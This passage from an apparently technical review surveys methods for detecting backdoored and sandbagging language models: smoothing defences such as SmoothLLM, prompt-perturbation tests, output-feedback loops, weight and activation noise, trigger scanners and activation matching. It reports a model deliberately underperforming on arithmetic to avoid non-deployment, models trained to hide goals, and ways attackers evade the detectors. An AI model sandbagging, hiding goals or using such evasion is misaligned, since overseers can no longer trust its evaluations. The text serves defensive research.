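Long outputs cause a second problem, because the method counts votes for classes and free text has no fixed classes. Suppose that 100 altered copies of a dangerous request all lead to refusals, each worded differently. The answers have an entropy of 6.6 bits, the maximum for 100 votes, if the tester treats each exact text as a class, but zero if the tester groups them all as refusals. The tester therefore needs a rule for sorting answers into classes, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, a keyword search, or a second model that acts as judge. Any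 certificate then applies to the model and the rule together, including the rule's mistakes. Language models also usually choose each token partly at random, so their answers vary even when the input stays the same, and the tester has to measure that variation first.

### Which kinds of noise carry a certificate

A certificate requires knowing how much the noisy copies of one prompt overlap with the noisy copies of a slightly different prompt. This overlap is easy to calculate if the noise hides words. Suppose a classifier votes on many copies of a 100-word text, each showing only ten randomly chosen words. If an attacker replaces some words, a copy that hides all of them is the same as before, so the classifier's vote on it can't change. Replacing one word affects 10% of the copies, replacing five affects 42%, and replacing six affects 48%. A unanimous vote therefore keeps its majority after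 any six replacements, but seven could overturn it. The drawback is that the classifier sees only a tenth of the text in each copy.

| What the tester perturbs | What a certificate can cover |
|---|---|
| Words, hidden or replaced at random | A limited number of replaced words |
| Words or characters, deleted at random | A limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements |
| The whole prompt, by paraphrase | Nothing in general, because nobody can calculate the overlap |
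| Embeddings | Changes to the embeddings up to a certain ℓ2 size |
| Activations | Changes of limited size at that layer |
| Weights | Changes of limited size to the weights, with the prompt fixed |

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues applies to Gaussian noise on the embeddings, but its radius is hard to express in terms of word changes. Let D be the distance between the embeddings of a word and its replacement. Even if 100,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius is only 3.8σ, so σ must be at least 0.26D to cover this one replacement. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the noise then moves the embedding of every word in the prompt by about 17D. A model would need training on such noise to cope with it. Inserting a word is even harder to cover, because it shifts all the words after it.

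Certificates for activations and weights don't limit what an attacker can do by changing the prompt. A small edit may change the activations a lot, and the theorem covers only what happens after the noisy layer.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, is the best-known early attempt to apply smoothing to chat models. It targets jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give answers it would normally refuse, and especially those that end in a meaningless string of characters found by automated search. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. It sorts the answers into refusals and compliant answers, and returns one from the larger group.

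SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack string stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. Suppose the string has 100 characters and each changes with a probability of 10%. If k is 5, the attack fails in about 98% of the copies and the vote is almost certain to be a refusal. If k is 12, it fails in only about 30% of them and usually succeeds overall. The defender can't calculate k without the attack, whereas the ordinary certificate can be calculated from the votes alone. Jailbreaks written in normal prose are also a problem, because a model can understand a persuasive story with some misspelt words. SmoothLLM is still a useful illustration of the idea, but it doesn't guarantee safety against jailbreaks in general.

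### Consistency under changed prompts

A tester who can only send prompts and read answers can look for triggers by changing the prompt, much as Gao and colleagues did when they replaced most of the words in film reviews. BBCaL, published by Hu, Guan and colleagues in 2024, alters an input step by step and measures how consistently the model labels it. BEAT, from 2025, looks for backdoors that switch off a chat model's refusals. It joins each prompt to a harmful request that the model normally refuses. If the prompt contains a trigger, the model tends to stop refusing, so its answers to the harmful request change sharply.

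BBCaL did badly in a later test. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026) planted four kinds of text trigger in classifiers built from two seven-billion-parameter language models, using five datasets. BBCaL's AUROC was often near or below 0.5, and fell as low as 0.075 for news topics. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, it often flagged no clean inputs and missed almost every attack. This is partly an artefact of the test, which flagged only scores above the threshold, when many inputs scored exactly at it.

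The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so ties can't explain a value of 0.075. Such a low value means the scores separated triggered inputs from clean ones quite well, but in the wrong direction. The same thing happened to TeCo on speech. The comparison comes from the makers of a competing detector, so an independent test would be useful.

Liu and Zou's own detector, Groundedness Drift, uses no perturbations. It prompts the classifier for a label and a short summary of its reasons, then checks how many of the summary's words come from the input. Ordinary backdoor training changes the label but doesn't train the model to write a matching explanation, so the summary often has little to do with the text. The AUROC was at least 0.94 in 39 of 40 tests, with a false positive rate of at most 3.7%. But when they also trained one model to give plausible explanations for triggered news articles,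 the AUROC fell to between 0.37 and 0.57. A longer procedure, which checks whether the quoted evidence supports the label, raised it to between 0.63 and 0.67. About half of the attacks still went undetected at a false positive rate of 10%.

### Feeding answers back as prompts

These tests examine one input at a time. To find out whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, a tester has to find the trigger or something close to it, and random edits almost never produce one. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, use the model's own answers as prompts instead. They start with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", send the answer back as the next prompt, and continue for up to ten steps. Each step is a new conversation, so the model receives only its last answer.

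The experiment used six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and planted backdoors. The triggers were requests such as "delete all files", and the models responded with the name of an attack category. Starting from 20 prompts per model, the loop set off a backdoor in 23 of 120 cases, across five of the six models. Sending the same prompt ten times worked in only one case.

Repeating a prompt finds little because it keeps sampling answers to the same harmless question. If the prompt sets off the backdoor with probability q, the chance of seeing it in R attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^R. With q at one in 10,000, that chance is 0.1% for ten attempts and about 10% for 1,000. The exception was "I lost my credentials can you help", which closely resembles some of the triggers and set off one model's backdoor all ten times.

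The loop works by feeding the model's answers back to it as prompts until it writes its own trigger. One chain started with "What is Python?" and soon drifted off the subject into repeated offers to help. At the eighth step the model wrote a request for database credentials, which activated the backdoor when it was fed back as a prompt. Hasan and Hossain explain that putting an answer in the user's position leads the model to write what a user would write next, and 80% of the user messages in their fine-tuning data were triggers.

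That is also the experiment's main weakness, because more realistic attacks poison 1% to 3% of the data, and the researchers say the loop could do much worse there. The tester must also be able to recognise a malicious answer. This experiment used a keyword search, which raised false alarms in two chains from a clean model because the model had mentioned surveillance in a harmless context. A tester who rejected a model after a single alarm would have rejected five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers found that limit by looking at these same results.

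### Noise in the weights

The most successful use of noise on language models has been to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A developer might make a model sandbag to avoid regulation, or the model might do so without the developer intending it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, reasoned that noise should almost never make a model that isn't sandbagging much better at a test. In a sandbagging model, the noise may raise the score by disabling whatever holds it down before destroying the ability being tested.

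They add Gaussian noise to the model's weights and raise σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drawing new noise each time. Above 0.01 the models' answers became incoherent. At every step the model takes the same test, and the result of one such sweep is the improvement ratio

φ = (best score at any noise level) / (score without noise)

Some models had instructions to answer badly. Others were password-locked, meaning they were trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it brings out the good behaviour. A full test consists of five sweeps and keeps the largest improvement ratio. The table gives example ratios.

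| Model | Test | How it underperformed | Honest version | Sandbagging version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B | School maths | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | School maths | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
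| Mistral Large | School maths | Incentive | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Tice and colleagues also checked how often a single sweep was enough to expose a model. They counted a sweep as a success if its ratio was above the highest recorded for the honest version of the same model on the same test. The success rate averaged 82%, ranging from 61% for Llama-3-8B to 100% for the password-locked Mistral-7B. A sweep covers about 100 noise levels, so these rates don't mean that one noisy copy would usually be enough.

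The test of Mistral Large was the most realistic. The model was instructed to do its best, but it then came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it scored above 5% in arithmetic. It answered 67% of 30 problems correctly. Two of the noisy versions answered all 30 correctly, and their written reasoning never mentioned the note. The effect depended on small details of the set-up, since removing a remark about monitoring from the prompt was enough to restore full performance.

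Noise can raise a model's score without revealing a hidden ability. A model that follows an instruction to get multiple-choice questions wrong can score below chance, and noise that only makes it guess would then raise its score. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 is possible only if it started below 10%, so guessing among four options would already give a ratio of more than 2.5. The maths results are more convincing because those questions have no options to guess from.

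Tice and colleagues argue that the improvement is distinctive enough to reveal sandbagging without an honest version of the model for comparison. But the honest Llama-3-8B's ratio in maths was 1.14, close to the sandbagging version's 1.18 on hazardous knowledge. A small classifier they trained on the ratios was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen. They also point out that harder tests may require more fragile skills, which the noise could destroy before it disables the sandbagging.

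This method is related to randomised smoothing but isn't an example of it. The tester perturbs the weights instead of the input and keeps the best of several hundred scores instead of the majority answer, so theorems about majorities don't apply. If a model's score doesn't improve, that doesn't prove the model isn't sandbagging.

### Noise in the activations

Noise in the activations has worked less well, except on easy cases. When a prompt told a small Qwen model to answer sums like a toddler who always makes mistakes, noise clearly increased the number of correct answers, as long as the model answered without reasoning first. A password-locked model was much harder to unlock. On 32 harder maths problems, noise didn't improve results when the model always chose the most probable next token. When it chose tokens at random, even the best of 100 noise vectors improved results only slightly.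 Repeatedly retraining the model on its best noisy answers didn't unlock it either.

These results don't contradict the fivefold improvement for DeepSeek-7B in the table, because the noise was added in a different place and the problems were harder. Searching for a direction that strongly changes the model's behaviour seems to work better than drawing one at random. On password-locked maths, such a search raised the score from 3% to 23%. BAN had the same advantage on image classifiers.

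Noise is less effective at revealing a model's secrets than its abilities. Researchers questioned a model that had a hidden goal and had been trained not to reveal it. At the best noise strength they tried, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its answers, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% without noise. In a sample of 100 answers, that raises the chance of at least one revealing answer from roughly 14% to 50%. But an auditor who doesn't know the goal would have to pick out that answer from about 99 others, and noise also makes models produce more strange and false statements.

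The training against disclosure may have made this an unusually difficult case. It could have given the model something like a reflex to avoid the subject, which noise might leave intact, whereas noise might disrupt a model that keeps a secret by reasoning about it. The Mistral Large transcripts fit that explanation, since the noisy versions that scored full marks had stopped reasoning about the incentive. The researchers also added the same noise vector at every position in the text and only in the middle layers, so adding noise differently might have worked better.

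A later experiment makes poor settings a less likely explanation for such failures in general. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested many layers and noise strengths on three kinds of secret-keeping model and used the best combination for each. Giving an auditor the noisy answers still didn't significantly improve its success at guessing the secret. Choosing tokens more randomly, with no noise in the activations, helped slightly.

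There is also little reason to expect the collapse onto a target class that *APEX* found in image classifiers. A backdoored language model may write insecure code or ignore its safety training, and many different outputs could count as either.

### Detectors that do not use noise

Two recent detectors search for the trigger or its subject more directly. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploit the tendency of language models to memorise the poisoned examples that planted the backdoor. They give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 settings for choosing tokens. The output often contains complete poisoned examples. Their scanner collects strings that appear repeatedly and tests short pieces of them as possible triggers.

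The scanner looks for three effects of a real trigger. The model gives the trigger little attention while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the normal answer. STRIP uses the second effect to detect triggers in images. The scanner then adds the ten best candidate triggers to ordinary prompts and checks whether any changes the model's behaviour.

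It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed phrase. It wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models, but a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 20%. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. The final check in that test used a program that looks for security flaws, so the tester had to suspect that kind of harm already.

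Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that part of a trigger is often enough. Their usual trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which is about five tokens long. In the smallest model, one of these tokens alone activated the backdoor about half the time. This helps the scanner, which doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, but it makes a vote over altered prompts a less reliable defence. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, all 12 characters of this trigger survive in only 28% of the copies. The majority vote would therefore be safe if the backdoor needed the exact trigger, but it might not be if a fragment is enough. The researchers expect that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and their scanner is meant only for fixed triggers.

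Activation-matched fine-tuning is designed for triggers defined by meaning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai start with a clean public model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy never learns the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and looks for the topics on which their activations differ most.

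One of their backdoors responded to expressions of obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, those that merely mentioned Harry Potter were 6.1 standard deviations above the average difference, although they didn't activate the backdoor. Noise tests on images also rely on inputs near the trigger having some effect, but here the tester explores that region with meaningful prompts instead of random changes. For a sandbagging model that did badly on multiple-choice questions, the group with that format was 12.7 standard deviations from the average. The signal was weak for political censorship in one of two Chinese models. The method couldn't recover a trigger that was an arbitrary string, but harmful requests stood out, which showed that someone had tampered with the model's refusals.

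The method produces a ranking, so something will be at the top even for a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues don't report how often someone reading the top of the list would wrongly conclude that a clean model had a backdoor. When the clean model used for comparison came from a different family, the signal from actual triggers fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. In a test on only one backdoor, an attacker who knew the method tried to keep the activations close to those of the clean model. The Harry Potter group dropped to 86th place at best, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time.

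| Method | What the tester needs | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the weights | Permission to alter the weights, and a test with known answers | 96% accuracy on unseen models | Looks only for underperformance |
| Feeding answers back | Prompts and answers, and a way to recognise malicious output | Flagged 5 of 6 backdoored models and 1 of 6 clean ones | 80% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned |
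| Groundedness Drift | Labels with explanations, and 256 clean inputs | AUROC of at least 0.94 in 39 of 40 tests | Fails if the attacker also trains the explanations |
| Trigger in the Haystack | The model's files | Found 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors, with no false alarms in 13 clean models | Needs a fixed trigger that the model has memorised |
| Activation matching | The model's activations, and a clean model, preferably from the same family | Usually ranks subjects related to the trigger near the top | Gives no verdict on the model |

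The results in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because each group tested different models and Groundedness Drift tests single inputs instead of whole models. For someone who has the model's files and suspects a fixed trigger, the evidence for the scanner is much stronger than the evidence for any noise test. Adding noise to the weights has the advantage when someone suspects a hidden ability, because it can make the model display that ability.

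The scanner and activation matching may also be useful together. Haselhorst and colleagues had their Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This procedure was simpler than the scanner's, so the result doesn't show that the scanner would have failed. When they scored the 512 texts by the difference in activations, the relevant one ranked second.
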